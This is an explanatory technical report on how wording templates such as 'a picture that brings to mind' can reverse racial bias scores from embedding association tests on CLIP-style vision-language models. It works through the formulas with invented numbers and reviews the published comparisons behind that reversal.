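# How Prompt Wording Changes Measured Bias in CLIP-Style Vision-Language Models

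## How CLIP compares images with words, and how a bias score is built on it

CLIP-style vision-language models score how well an image matches a piece of text, and researchers use those scores to measure racial, gender, weight and other biases. In one published comparison, placing the test words inside the template "a picture that brings to mind" instead of using them alone reversed the direction of a racial bias score.

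The effect of a few extra words on measured bias depends on what the model computes from a text and how the bias score is calculated from the result.

### Two encoders and one space

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI published and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). It has two parts: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a piece of text. All the embeddings have the same length, so we can treat each image or text as an arrow in a single space and compare any two of them. A CLIP-style model is any model that has one encoder for images and one for text and is trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings.

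The comparison itself is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the arrows don't affect it.

CLIP's encoders learn which images and texts belong together from 400 million pairs that Radford and colleagues collected from the internet. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. A simpler baseline, which predicted only the set of words in the caption, learned to recognise the classes in a standard photograph benchmark three times faster. Training the model to match images with texts instead of predicting words was another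 four times more efficient, and CLIP uses this method. At each training step, the model receives a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) and computes the similarity of every image to every text, which gives N² similarities. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N false ones.

The text encoder produces one embedding for the whole text, which it reads off at the marker that ends the input. All five words in "a photo of a nurse" contribute to that embedding, so any template placed around "nurse" can change it.

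The training also gives the absolute level of the similarities no fixed meaning. The loss depends only on the differences between similarities in a batch, so adding 0.1 to all of them would not change it. A cosine of 0.25 between a photograph and a word is high or low only relative to other cosines from the same model.

Classification uses the similarities in just this relative way. In zero-shot classification, a user sorts images into classes for which the model has had no special training. The user writes one text per class, the model compares the image with each text, and a formula known as the softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

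probability of label i = exp(k · cosᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k · cosⱼ)

Here k is a scale factor (the inverse of the "temperature") that the model learns in training, and which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. A factor this large turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Suppose k is 100 and a photograph has a similarity of 0.26 to "dog" and 0.24 to "cat". The gap of 0.02 becomes 2 in the exponent, which gives "dog" a probability of 88%. If another wording of the two labels halves the gap, the probability of "dog" drops to 73%, and if it reverses the gap, "cat" becomes the more probable label.

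### Where "a photo of a ..." came from

The photo template began as a way to raise accuracy. Radford and colleagues found two problems with giving the text encoder bare class names from existing datasets. First, some names were ambiguous. ImageNet, the photograph benchmark mentioned above, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer", a dog breed in a dataset of pets, could also mean an athlete when the encoder has only the word. Second, the training texts are usually full sentences describing the picture, so a single word is an unusual input. "A photo of a {label}." is more like the captions in the training set.

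On ImageNet, this one template raised accuracy by 1.3% over bare class names. On specialised datasets, templates that named the type of subject worked well, such as adding "a type of pet" for cats and dogs or writing "a satellite photo of a ..." for satellite images. Radford and colleagues also wrote 80 templates for ImageNet, including "a photo of a big ..." and "a photo of a small ...", and averaged the resulting embeddings into one for each label. This added a further 3.5%, for a total gain of almost 5%. Across 36 datasets, the average gain was also close to 5 points, roughly what four times the computing power would have achieved with bare names.

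Those figures are from 2021 and concern object recognition, so only part of the case for the template applies to bias tests. The argument from captions still holds, because a bare word is as odd an input in a bias test as in classification. But the accuracy gains don't carry over, because they were measured against the correct label that comes with each ImageNet photograph. There is no correct answer for how close a photograph of a Black man should be to the word "pleasant", and a wording that helps CLIP distinguish the bird called a crane from the machine may or may not measure bias better.

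### From reaction times to cosines

One widely used way of turning embeddings into a bias score comes from social psychology. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from how fast they sort words using two keys. Subjects first sort flower names from insect names, then pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Next they do both tasks together, with flowers and pleasant words sharing one key, for example, and insects and unpleasant words sharing the other. They then practise with the flower and insect keys swapped, and repeat the combined task with insects and pleasant words sharing a key. The score is the difference in speed between the two combined tasks. Most people are faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key.

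The first experiment had 32 students and 25 words for each category. A later one replaced the flowers and insects with first names that Americans would recognise as Black or White. The White subjects, including those who described themselves as unprejudiced, were generally faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words.

The design measures only how the two groups compare. Whenever Black names and pleasant words share one key, White names and unpleasant words share the other, and Greenwald and colleagues note that the task they label "Black + pleasant" could equally be called "White + unpleasant". A subject who is faster in one arrangement may like one group, dislike the other, or like both to different degrees. The paper's abstract therefore uses the term "differential association".

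*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes a dispute among psychologists over what a score of zero on the test means. Blanton and colleagues argued that the point of no racial preference lies about half a standard deviation above zero, so the test overstates by about 30% the share of people who prefer White to Black. Cvencek and colleagues responded with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents, whose results almost exactly matched a prediction that depends on the zero point being right. The review sides with Cvencek and colleagues, though its first author, Greenwald, invented the test.

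Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) extended this approach from people to machines in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They studied word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to surround it. A draft from the year before, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, explains the reasoning. They treated closeness in the vector space as the counterpart of a fast response. They represented each concept with a small set of words, because any single word has several meanings and gives a noisy measurement, and they took the sets from the psychological studies to avoid choosing the words themselves. In vectors from a web crawl of 840 billion words and word fragments, flower names were closer to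 pleasant words than insect names were, and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were.

Soon afterwards, the test was extended with templates. To test models that encode whole sentences, the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) puts each word into several short ones, such as "This is Adam.", "There is Adam." and "Adam is here." *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2021) describes such sentences as "semantically bleached", meaning that only the inserted word is assumed to carry meaning. That assumption is doubtful if changing the template can reverse a bias score.

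Steed and Caliskan adapted the test to pictures. Their two models were trained on photographs without labels or captions and had no text encoder, so the test had to use pictures to represent every concept, including "pleasant" and "unpleasant". Of 15 associations documented in earlier work, 8 appeared in the models in the expected form. Steed and Caliskan caution that a positive result on any test of this type is about the particular pictures in the sample, and applies to a social group only to the extent that those pictures represent it.

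A CLIP-style model lets a researcher mix the two forms. Because its encoders share a space, one side of the test can be photographs of people and the other side words. The researcher then chooses the wording separately from the photographs. The photo template suits nouns that name visible things, but the classic list of pleasant words includes "freedom", "honest" and "loyal", which produce unnatural captions such as "A photo of a loyal".

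### The formulas, and a small example

The general name for these procedures is the embedding association test (EAT). It has two sets of targets, X and Y, such as photographs of two groups of people, and two sets of attributes, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The words and images that stand for them are the stimuli. For a single target stimulus w, the association score is its mean similarity to the A words minus its mean similarity to the B words:

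s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

A positive s means that the image lies closer to the A words. The effect size d then compares the two groups:

d = [mean over x in X of s(x, A, B) − mean over y in Y of s(y, A, B)] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y together

Suppose there are two photographs in each group, one pleasant word and one unpleasant word. The similarities below are invented.

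| Photograph | Similarity to pleasant word | Similarity to unpleasant word | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| X2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| Y1 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Y2 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.05 |

Group X has a mean s of −0.015 and group Y has a mean of −0.045, so the difference is −0.015 − (−0.045) = 0.03. The denominator is the standard deviation of all four scores. Their mean is −0.03, and they deviate from it by 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02. The squared deviations add up to 0.001. May and colleagues follow the earlier work in using the unbiased estimate of the standard deviation, which divides this sum by one less than the number of stimuli (4 − 1 = 3) and takes the square root. This gives about 0.0183, so d = 0.03 / 0.0183 ≈ 1.64.

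A d of 1.64 is very large. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give 2 as the maximum, and with only four photographs and the unbiased estimate, the maximum is about 1.73. Yet the cosines behind this d differ by only a few hundredths. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so if every s in the table shrank to a tenth of its size, d would still be 1.64. The score d measures how well the two groups separate relative to the spread of the scores, not how far apart they are in the model's space.

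The effect size also isn't comparable with those from the human test, so psychologists' customary labels (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) don't apply to it. In the human test, the variation comes from differences between people. The draft's flower test produced an effect size of 1.50 from word vectors, compared with 1.35 in the human study, but its "subjects" were words, so it could not measure how associations differ from one writer to another. Steed and Caliskan warn against direct comparison for images too.

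The p-value asks how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the group labels meant nothing. The test statistic is the difference between the sums of the association scores:

S(X, Y) = Σ over x in X of s(x, A, B) − Σ over y in Y of s(y, A, B)

One pools all the target stimuli, splits them in every possible way into two sets Xᵢ and Yᵢ of equal size, and counts:

p = share of splits in which S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) ≥ S(X, Y)

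In the example, S is −0.03 − (−0.09) = 0.06. Four photographs can be split into two labelled pairs in six ways, which give S values of 0.06, 0.02, 0, 0, −0.02 and −0.06. Only the original split reaches 0.06, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. With two photographs per group, p cannot be lower than this. An effect size can therefore be near its maximum without being statistically significant, because there are too few images.

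The published formulas have ">" where the one above has "≥". The difference matters on a sample this small because ">" would give p = 0. May and colleagues adopted "≥" as the more conservative choice. They count every split when there are up to 100,000 and draw a random sample of splits when there are more.

### What "direction" can mean

A report that a model associates group Y with unpleasantness may be based on any of three quantities, which give different results in the table above.

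A positive d, as in the example, means that group X's photographs are closer to "pleasant", relative to "unpleasant", than group Y's. A negative d means the reverse. Like the human test, d compares two groups and does not measure either one alone. It would be positive even if both groups leaned towards "pleasant", as long as X leaned further.

The single-group direction is the sign of one group's mean s. Here both means are negative, so photographs of both X and Y lean towards "unpleasant" on average. The positive d shows only that the lean is weaker for X, not that the model associates X more with "pleasant" than with "unpleasant".

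Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used a single-target score for words, dividing each word's s by the standard deviation of its similarities to all the attribute words. For 50 occupations, the score for closeness to female rather than male words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers in each job in the United States who were women. This is good evidence that scores for single words can order occupations correctly. It is weaker evidence about the zero point, which determines the direction of a single group's score, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

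Before any subtraction, the photographs of group Y are closer on average than those of group X to both words. Their similarity to "pleasant" is 0.215, compared with 0.195 for X, and their similarity to "unpleasant" is 0.26, compared with 0.21. The score s measures only the difference between the two similarities.

Different uses of the model depend on different quantities. An image search for the pleasant word ranks photographs by raw similarity and would return Y1, Y2, X1 and X2 in that order, putting group Y first even though d shows it as less associated with pleasantness. Zero-shot labelling depends on s. With one word on each side, k times s is the logarithm of the odds of "pleasant" against "unpleasant", so with k at 100 the probability of "unpleasant" would be 73% for X1 and more than 99% for Y2. All four photographs would be labelled "unpleasant", so a count of labels would show no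 difference between the groups.

A reversal is a change in the sign of a bias score when only the wording changes. Because d and a single group's s each have their own sign, a claim that a template reversed a bias is incomplete without the name of the score that changed sign.

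## The algebra of a reversal: what a template must change to flip the sign

The sign of d depends on the dot product of two vectors, one built from the photographs and one from the words. A template doesn't affect the photographs, so it can reverse d only by changing the word vector. Most of the ways it could change that vector don't change the sign.

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) contains the first step of the derivation below. The remaining steps, which apply it to templates, are this report's own reasoning from the definitions and use invented numbers. The experiments come after the derivation.

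### From the formula to one dot product

If we scale every embedding to length 1, which changes no cosine, each cosine is simply a dot product:

cos(w, a) = w · a

The association score s of a photograph w is a difference between two mean similarities, and averaging the words first and taking the dot product afterwards gives the same number. Write ā for the mean embedding of the A words and b̄ for that of the B words:

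s(w, A, B) = w · ā − w · b̄ = w · (ā − b̄) = w · v

The vector v = ā − b̄ points from the unpleasant words towards the pleasant ones, and s measures how far a photograph lies along it. The same trick works for the photographs. With x̄ and ȳ for the mean embeddings of groups X and Y, the numerator of d is

x̄ · v − ȳ · v = (x̄ − ȳ) · v = g · v

where g = x̄ − ȳ. The whole effect size is therefore

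d = (g · v) / (standard deviation of w · v over all w in X and Y)

The denominator is positive unless every photograph has the same score, in which case d is undefined. So d has the same sign as g · v, which is positive when the angle between g and v is less than 90 degrees, negative when it is greater, and zero when they are perpendicular. Schröder and colleagues use the perpendicular case to prove that d can be zero even when individual items lean clearly towards one attribute.

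Photographs never pass through the text encoder, so a new template cannot move g. Everything it does to the numerator, it does through v.

### What a template can do to v

**It can add the same vector to every word.** Suppose the template turns each embedding a into a + t and each b into b + t. Then

v′ = (ā + t) − (b̄ + t) = v

Each photograph's similarity to every word changes by w · t. If the template resembles an ordinary caption, w · t is likely to be positive, which raises all the similarities. But each photograph's similarities rise by the same amount for pleasant and unpleasant words, so its s stays the same, as do d, the p-value of d and the single-group directions. (Subtracting the embedding of one neutral prompt from every word's embedding would leave d unchanged for the same reason.) An image search could still rank the photographs differently, because w · t varies between photographs.

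*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera et al., 2023) gives a general version of this result. It calls a set of text embeddings decomposable if each one is a sum of vectors, one for each part of the text. It proves that this holds exactly when the difference between two texts' embeddings does not depend on the parts the texts share. For two words in the same template, the shared part is the template. If CLIP's embeddings were perfectly decomposable, the difference between "a photo of a gift" and "a photo of a poison" would be the same in any other template, and no template could reverse a score.

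A template can also shrink the differences between words, since texts that share most of their words may well end up closer together. Suppose the template adds t and multiplies each word's own contribution by the same positive number c, so that a becomes t + ca. Then v′ = cv, and every photograph's s is multiplied by c. This multiplies both the numerator of d and the standard deviation by c, so d stays the same. If c is below 1, zero-shot labelling would give less confident probabilities, but the same label would come first.

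A negative c would reverse every score. If the text encoder handled negation as a reader does, a template such as "this is not [word]" should come closest to doing this.

**It can affect different words differently.** Let the embedding become t + ca + r(a), where r(a) is a leftover specific to the word. Write ρ for the mean leftover of the A words minus the mean leftover of the B words. Then

v′ = cv + ρ

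g · v′ = c(g · v) + g · ρ

If g · v was positive, the sign flips exactly when g · ρ is negative and larger in size than c(g · v), which is harder to satisfy when the original gap is wide. The leftovers must differ on average between the two word lists, in the direction that opposes the original gap. Averaging over a list of 25 words reduces random word-to-word variation in the leftovers to about a fifth, but it would not remove a systematic difference between the lists. Grammar could plausibly cause such a difference if one list contains more adjectives that fit the photo template badly.

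Scaling to unit length complicates the two harmless cases, because it comes after the template has done its work and divides each embedding by its own length. Take one pleasant word a, one unpleasant word b and a template vector t of length 1, with a · t = 0.62 and b · t = 0.60. The sum a + t then has length √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.62) = 1.800, and b + t has length 1.789. Now suppose g · a = 0.0202, g · b = 0.0200 and g · t = 0.02. The bare words give a gap of +0.0002. With the template, the gap is

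(0.0202 + 0.02) / 1.800 − (0.0200 + 0.02) / 1.789 ≈ −0.00003

The sign flipped even though the template added the same vector to both words. The pleasant word was already slightly closer to t, so its sum was longer, and dividing by that length reduced its dot product with g more. This happened only because the initial gap was tiny. If g · a had been 0.022, the gap would have started at 0.002 and stayed positive.

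So a template that adds a shared vector or shrinks all differences equally leaves d nearly, but not exactly, unchanged. In every case, a reversal requires v to rotate.

The algebra cannot predict which templates will rotate v, because the leftovers depend on what the text encoder learned in training. A template that leaves v almost unchanged for one pair of word lists may rotate it for another, so the only way to find out is to compute the embeddings for each template and pair of lists.

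### A reversal from a four-degree rotation

CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show a reversal. Suppose the difference between the groups' mean image embeddings is g = (0.02, −0.10). The bare words give v = (0.06, 0.01), and the template changes v to v′ = (0.05, 0.012).

g · v = 0.02 × 0.06 − 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0012 − 0.0010 = +0.0002

g · v′ = 0.02 × 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.012 = 0.0010 − 0.0012 = −0.0002

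If the standard deviation of the photographs' scores is 0.0002 with either wording, d goes from +1 to −1.

| Wording | Word vector | Angle to g | Dot product with g | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare words | (0.06, 0.01) | 88.2° | +0.0002 | +1 |
| Template | (0.05, 0.012) | 92.2° | −0.0002 | −1 |

The template flipped the sign by rotating the word vector about four degrees. Two degrees would have been enough, because g and v were nearly perpendicular to begin with. The template also shortened the vector by about 15%, which does not affect the sign.

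With a different pair of groups, the same template would not have flipped the sign. If g were (0.10, 0.02), a vector of the same length, the dot product would only fall from 0.0062 to 0.0052. How easily a score reverses therefore depends on the photographs as well as the words. But no rotation is safe for every comparison, because for any v′ that points in a new direction, some possible g gives opposite signs for v and v′. Trager and colleagues prove a closely related result, that text embeddings must be decomposable if two texts are to keep their order in every context for every possible image embedding.

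The comparative direction is also easier to reverse than the single-group direction. Suppose group X has a mean s of −0.0200 and group Y a mean of −0.0202, so that X's mean is higher by 0.0002. If the template lowers X's mean by 0.0004 and leaves Y's unchanged, Y's mean becomes higher. Both groups still lean towards "unpleasant" by almost the same amount as before.

### Large effect sizes and small p-values from tiny gaps

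In the example, a gap of 0.0002 produces a d of 1, although similarities between photographs and words in this kind of model are often around 0.2. The d can be that large because the photographs' scores also vary very little.

Schröder and colleagues prove that d reaches its limits of 2 and −2 (with a standard deviation that divides by the number of stimuli) when all the members of each group have the same score, however close the two groups' scores are. Widening the gap between the group means raises d if the spread within each group stays the same. An earlier draft, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), therefore overstates the result when it says that the difference between the means does not affect the effect size. The statement is right when there is no spread within the groups, because any gap then gives a d of 2 or −2.

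They also tested this on real models, including DistilBERT, a small language model in which they scored job titles for closeness to male or female words. With a smaller selection of titles, the stereotypically male and female jobs separated more clearly, yet d was lower. They conclude that the test can confirm a bias but should not be used to measure its size. Templates add a further problem, because d can be near 1 whether g and v are a safe distance from perpendicular or within two degrees of it. In the racial comparison that reversed in *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024), the mean similarities to two decimal places give a gap of 0.00 with either wording.

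A significant p-value doesn't rule out a reversal under another template either. The permutation test regroups the photographs but keeps the words and their template fixed, so it tests the gap along only one v. With 20 photographs per group, a d of 1 would give a p-value well below 0.01. In the example, the bare words would therefore give a significant result favouring X, and the template would give an equally significant one favouring Y (with the test run in the other direction).

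Both p-values would be correct. Each rules out chance in how the photographs fell into groups, but only for one wording, because the calculation never varies the wording. Adding photographs would only make the estimates of g · v and g · v′ more precise, and their true values have opposite signs.

### Do templates affect CLIP's words differently?

If CLIP's text embeddings were perfectly additive, templates would hardly matter to d. The evidence suggests that they are roughly additive, with exceptions.

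Trager and colleagues plotted the embeddings of six texts that combined "a photo of a" or "a picture of a" with "place", "object" or "person". Perfect additivity would produce a triangular prism with parallel edges. The plot showed roughly that shape, and changing "photo" to "picture" moved the embeddings less than changing the noun did. This is close to the harmless case, in which changing the template shifts every embedding by the same vector. But the two templates are near-synonyms, and the comparison does not cover the larger step from a bare word to a template.

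They also tested additivity on photographs labelled with an object and an attribute. The usual method compares each image with a caption for every possible pair, which in one dataset means 28,175 captions. They replaced these with sums built from only 360 vectors. Accuracy at naming the right pair rose from 7.7% to 11.5% in that dataset, but fell from 12.4% to 10.8% in a second dataset, of shoes. Discarding the interactions between words therefore did little harm overall, though accuracies this low are weak evidence.

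The phrase "green house" is an exception in the same paper. When an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder received the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green". Averaging over several objects recovered the plain colour. This is the kind of leftover that can rotate v, though here it comes from a neighbouring noun rather than a template.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) finds partial additivity in image embeddings too. It reports that in pre-trained models, directions that belong to the same concept are very similar, but directions for different concepts are only partly perpendicular.

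The most direct evidence on templates comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP*. "Bias" here means that CLIP's choice of label depends partly on how well an image matches the template, apart from the class name, and does not refer to social bias. They classified the images in 11 datasets twice, once with bare class names and once with "a photo of a ...". Average accuracy rose from 62.12% to 64.00% with the template, but 4.93% of images went from a correct label to a wrong one.

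The second figure matters more here because a template that adds a shared vector and shrinks all differences equally cannot change which label comes first for a given image. Every changed label is therefore a sign that the template affected some class names differently from others, directly or through the scaling to unit length. Accuracy rose by 1.88 points even though 4.93% of images went from right to wrong, so another 6.81% must have gone from wrong to right. In total, the template changed the label of at least 11.7% of images.

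The effect varied a good deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy, bare names | Accuracy, template | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech (general objects) | 87.22% | 93.38% | 1.29% |
| Pets | 81.92% | 88.36% | 1.47% |
| ImageNet | 64.08% | 66.68% | 4.82% |
| DTD (textures) | 45.80% | 44.32% | 8.21% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 46.38% | 42.38% | 9.79% |

According to the paper's text, the template raised accuracy on all 11 datasets, but the paper's own figures show that accuracy fell on textures and satellite images. "A photo of a ..." is also an awkward description of those subjects.

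None of this measures how far a template rotates v for pleasant and unpleasant words. A very small rotation can swap two nearly tied labels, and a dataset with many similar classes has many near-ties. A bias test also averages over a list of words on each side, which cancels some of the variation that can change a single label.

Zhang and colleagues also measured template-sample similarity, the cosine between an image and the template with the class name left blank. Images that scored higher were also more similar to the full prompts for every class, as a shared vector t would produce. They sorted the images in the satellite dataset into bins of 400 by this score and found a correlation of 0.9 between the bins' scores and their accuracy. They also report a correlation of −0.98 on the same dataset for CLIP without training on the task, and they do not explain the change of sign. Correlations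 between bins also look stronger than correlations between single images, because averaging removes most of the noise. The result is weaker evidence of interaction than the changed labels are, since images that resemble the template may simply be easier or harder to classify.

To remove the effect of template similarity, researchers used "empty prompts". They asked GPT-4 for 100 words or phrases that convey emptiness, kept the 25 closest on average to the class names, and put each into the template, as in "a photo of a Vacant." They then trained CLIP until each empty prompt was about equally similar to every training image, and kept this as an extra goal while training on a few labelled examples. With one labelled example per class, the correction raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 73.6%, and accuracy on satellite images from 72.3% to 78.4%. In a test with four examples per class, ordinary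 training weakened the correlation between template similarity and accuracy from −0.98 to −0.54, and the correction brought it to −0.05. The advantage disappeared with more than about 28 examples per class.

The method would need care when testing pleasantness, because some of the supposedly empty words, such as "Desolate", "Forsaken" and "Clean", are far from neutral.

*DEFTS* (2026) compared bare class names, "a photo of a ..." and hand-written templates suited to each dataset. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with better templates. The template made much less difference in a second test, which used the text embeddings only to define a subspace. This test projected the images into that subspace, averaged them by class, and assigned each test image to the nearest average. The texts seem to pick out a similarly useful part of the embedding space with any of the templates, but their exact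 positions within it shift, which is enough to rotate v.

### An association that survived rewording

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) found an association in CLIP that hardly depended on the wording. They placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side, making 494 pairs, and had CLIP match each picture with texts such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple", with five colours to choose from. The right colour scored highest 92.9% of the time with a single object, but only 1.1% of the time with two. In 93.2% of the two-object cases, the top colour was that of the *other* object, so a picture of a lemon and an aubergine matched "purple" best when the text was about the lemon.

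Their explanation is that CLIP treats text as a bag of concepts. "Lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour, so adding "purple" covers more of the picture than repeating "yellow". The pattern held across nine versions of CLIP with image encoders of different sizes.

The association remained when they varied the prompt to just the object and the colour, to a version with the two swapped ("The color of [color] is [object]"), and to the meaningless "This prompt is random [object] [color]". It also remained with "The color of [object] is not [color]", so negation did not reverse it, although negation is the obvious candidate for a template that reverses every score.

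The algebra is consistent with both this result and the changed labels in the study by Zhang and colleagues. When the other object's colour wins in 93% of pictures, the typical picture is probably far from a tie, and a modest rotation would not change the outcome. A racial comparison with a gap of 0.0002 is so close to a tie that a similar rotation could reverse it. Stability is also easier to achieve in the colour test because colours, unlike pleasantness, are visible in a photograph, and because each picture is scored separately, without the subtraction between groups that makes g small.

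Yamada and colleagues also made pictures of objects in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green aubergine. The association nearly vanished on these pictures. The right colour came first in 43.6% of cases and the other object's colour in 51.7%. They tested rewording only on the naturally coloured pictures, although a change of wording would be most likely to change which colour came first on the unnatural ones, where the two colours were almost even.

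## The controlled comparison: single words against "a picture that brings to mind"

Testing whether a template reverses a real model's scores requires running the same test twice and changing only the wording. Wolfe and colleagues did this for five tests on one CLIP model. The racial reversal comes from this comparison, which is a small part of a paper about splitting the embedding association test into more informative pieces.

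### The model, the pictures and the words

The model was CLIP-ViT-L14-336, which Wolfe and colleagues call the best performing of the CLIP models OpenAI trained. The name describes the image encoder, a large network that cuts a picture 336 pixels wide into patches 14 pixels wide.

The targets were pictures Steed and Caliskan had assembled for their image-only test. For flowers, insects, men and women, they started with the psychologists' word lists and found about five pictures for each word, mostly through Google image search. They preferred plain backgrounds and rejected cartoons and pictures containing text. For race and weight, they reused the pictures from the human tests, with six for each racial group and ten for each weight group.

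The attributes were words from the lists of Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. Three tests (flowers and insects, White and Black people, thin and heavy people) used 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. The fourth compared pictures of men and women using eight career words, such as "salary", and eight family words, such as "relatives". The fifth compared pictures of science and the arts using eight male words, such as "uncle" and "he", and eight female words, such as "aunt" and "she".

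Wolfe and colleagues ran each test with the attribute words alone and then with each word inside the template "a picture that brings to mind [word]". Using the words alone is closest to the human test, which shows single words on a screen. The template follows Radford and colleagues' advice to give CLIP text that resembles a caption, but it uses "picture" instead of "photo" because some of the images were not photographs. Wolfe and colleagues say the phrase also fits the human test, presumably because "brings to mind" expresses an association. It works better than "a photo of a" for an abstract noun such as "freedom", but it is still awkward with an adjective such as "loyal".

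The paper's appendix gives bare-word results for eleven tests on this model, and Wolfe and colleagues repeated the five that had come out positive and significant.

### Three levels of measurement

Wolfe and colleagues designed the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) to distinguish between results that look alike when measured only by d. In an older set of word vectors, d for pleasantness is 1.21 when young people's names are compared with old people's names, and 1.53 when musical instruments are compared with weapons. Both values are large, positive and significant. But weapons are closer to the unpleasant words, while old people's names are closer to the pleasant ones, though less so than young people's names. The ML-EAT therefore reports three sets of numbers.

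Level 1 is the usual effect size d, which compares the two target groups.

Level 2 gives each target group a score of its own. For a group T and a word a, first average over the pictures:

u(T, a) = mean over t in T of cos(t, a)

Then compare the two word lists:

Level 2 effect size of T = [mean over a in A of u(T, a) − mean over b in B of u(T, b)] / standard deviation of u(T, x) over all words x in A and B together

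The numerator equals the group's mean association score s, so its sign gives the single-group direction. The denominator measures how much the scores vary across words, whereas the denominator of d measures how much they vary across pictures. Suppose a group's average similarity is 0.17 to "love", 0.15 to "gift", 0.19 to "filth" and 0.17 to "jail". The numerator is 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02, the standard deviation of the four values is about 0.016, and the Level 2 score is about −1.2. A difference of only 0.02 in average similarity therefore produces a strong lean towards "unpleasant" by the standards of this test.

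The significance test changes in the same way. The Level 2 test reshuffles the words between the two lists and keeps the pictures fixed, instead of reshuffling the pictures between the groups. Neither test varies the template.

Level 3 reports the mean and standard deviation of the cosine similarities for each of the four pairings of target group and attribute.

Wolfe and colleagues derive "EAT patterns" from the Level 2 scores. A group counts as associated with an attribute if its Level 2 score is significant and at least 0.2 in size. Each group can lean towards attribute A, attribute B or neither, so two groups have nine possible patterns. They call a pattern divergent if the groups lean towards different attributes, uniform if they lean towards the same one, singular if only one group leans, and non-directional if neither does.

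### Five scores, two wordings

An asterisk marks the scores that Wolfe and colleagues report as significant. A positive d means the first group leans further towards the first attribute.

| Targets | Attributes | d, bare words | d, template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower / insect | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.88* | 1.84* | −0.04 |
| White / Black | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.05* | −1.20* | −2.25 |
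| Thin / heavy | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.58* | 1.42* | −0.16 |
| Male / female | Career / family | 0.46* | 0.29 | −0.17 |
| Science / arts | Male / female | 0.81* | 0.49 | −0.32 |

The race test favours White people with bare words but favours Black people, by a slightly larger score, with the template. Both results are significant. A researcher who ran only one version would not see that the wording reverses the result.

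The flower score hardly changes, and the weight score keeps its sign and significance. Both gender scores keep their sign but lose significance. This matters less than it may suggest, partly because the career score started close to the threshold. It fell by 0.17, while the weight score fell by 0.16 and stayed significant. The threshold also differs between tests. A d of 0.46 is significant for career and family, where Steed and Caliskan had 40 pictures of each gender, but 0.49 is not significant for science and the arts, where they had 21 pictures of each subject.

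The race score changed sign even though it started at more than twice the career score, which kept its sign.

The asterisk on −1.20 does not fit the paper's p-value formula, which counts the regroupings that give a *larger* difference than the observed one. Under that formula, a strongly negative score should have a p-value near 1, so Wolfe and colleagues must have tested the negative scores in the other direction, or in both. With six pictures per group, an ordinary t-test gives a d of 1.05 a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 and a two-sided p-value about twice that, so the asterisk on the bare-word score probably comes from a one-sided test. If the direction of the test follows the sign of the result, chance alone produces a "significant" score about 10% of the time, not 5%. The bare-word race score is therefore the less reliable of the two, although it is the one that agrees with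 the human test.

### Why the bias patterns did not change

Wolfe and colleagues point out that the EAT pattern is the same with either wording in all five tests, even the one that reversed. The reason is in the Level 2 scores, where a positive score means a lean towards "pleasant", "career" or "male".

| Group | Bare words | Template | Pattern of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.87* | 1.04* | Divergent |
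| Insect | −1.03* | −0.74* | |
| White | −1.27* | −0.94* | Uniform (unpleasant) |
| Black | −1.40* | −0.87* | |
| Thin | −0.44 | −0.24 | Singular (heavy, unpleasant) |
| Heavy | −0.90* | −0.51* | |
| Male | 1.66* | 1.25* | Uniform (career) |
| Female | 1.54* | 1.09* | |
| Science | 0.19 | −0.53 | Non-directional |
| Arts | −0.33 | −0.80 | |

Pictures of White people and of Black people both lean clearly towards "unpleasant", with or without the template. The Black group leans further with single words (−1.40 against −1.27), and the White group leans further with the template (−0.94 against −0.87). Level 1 captures only this change in order. Level 2 treats each group separately, and because neither group comes near zero, its pattern stays uniform even though they swap places.

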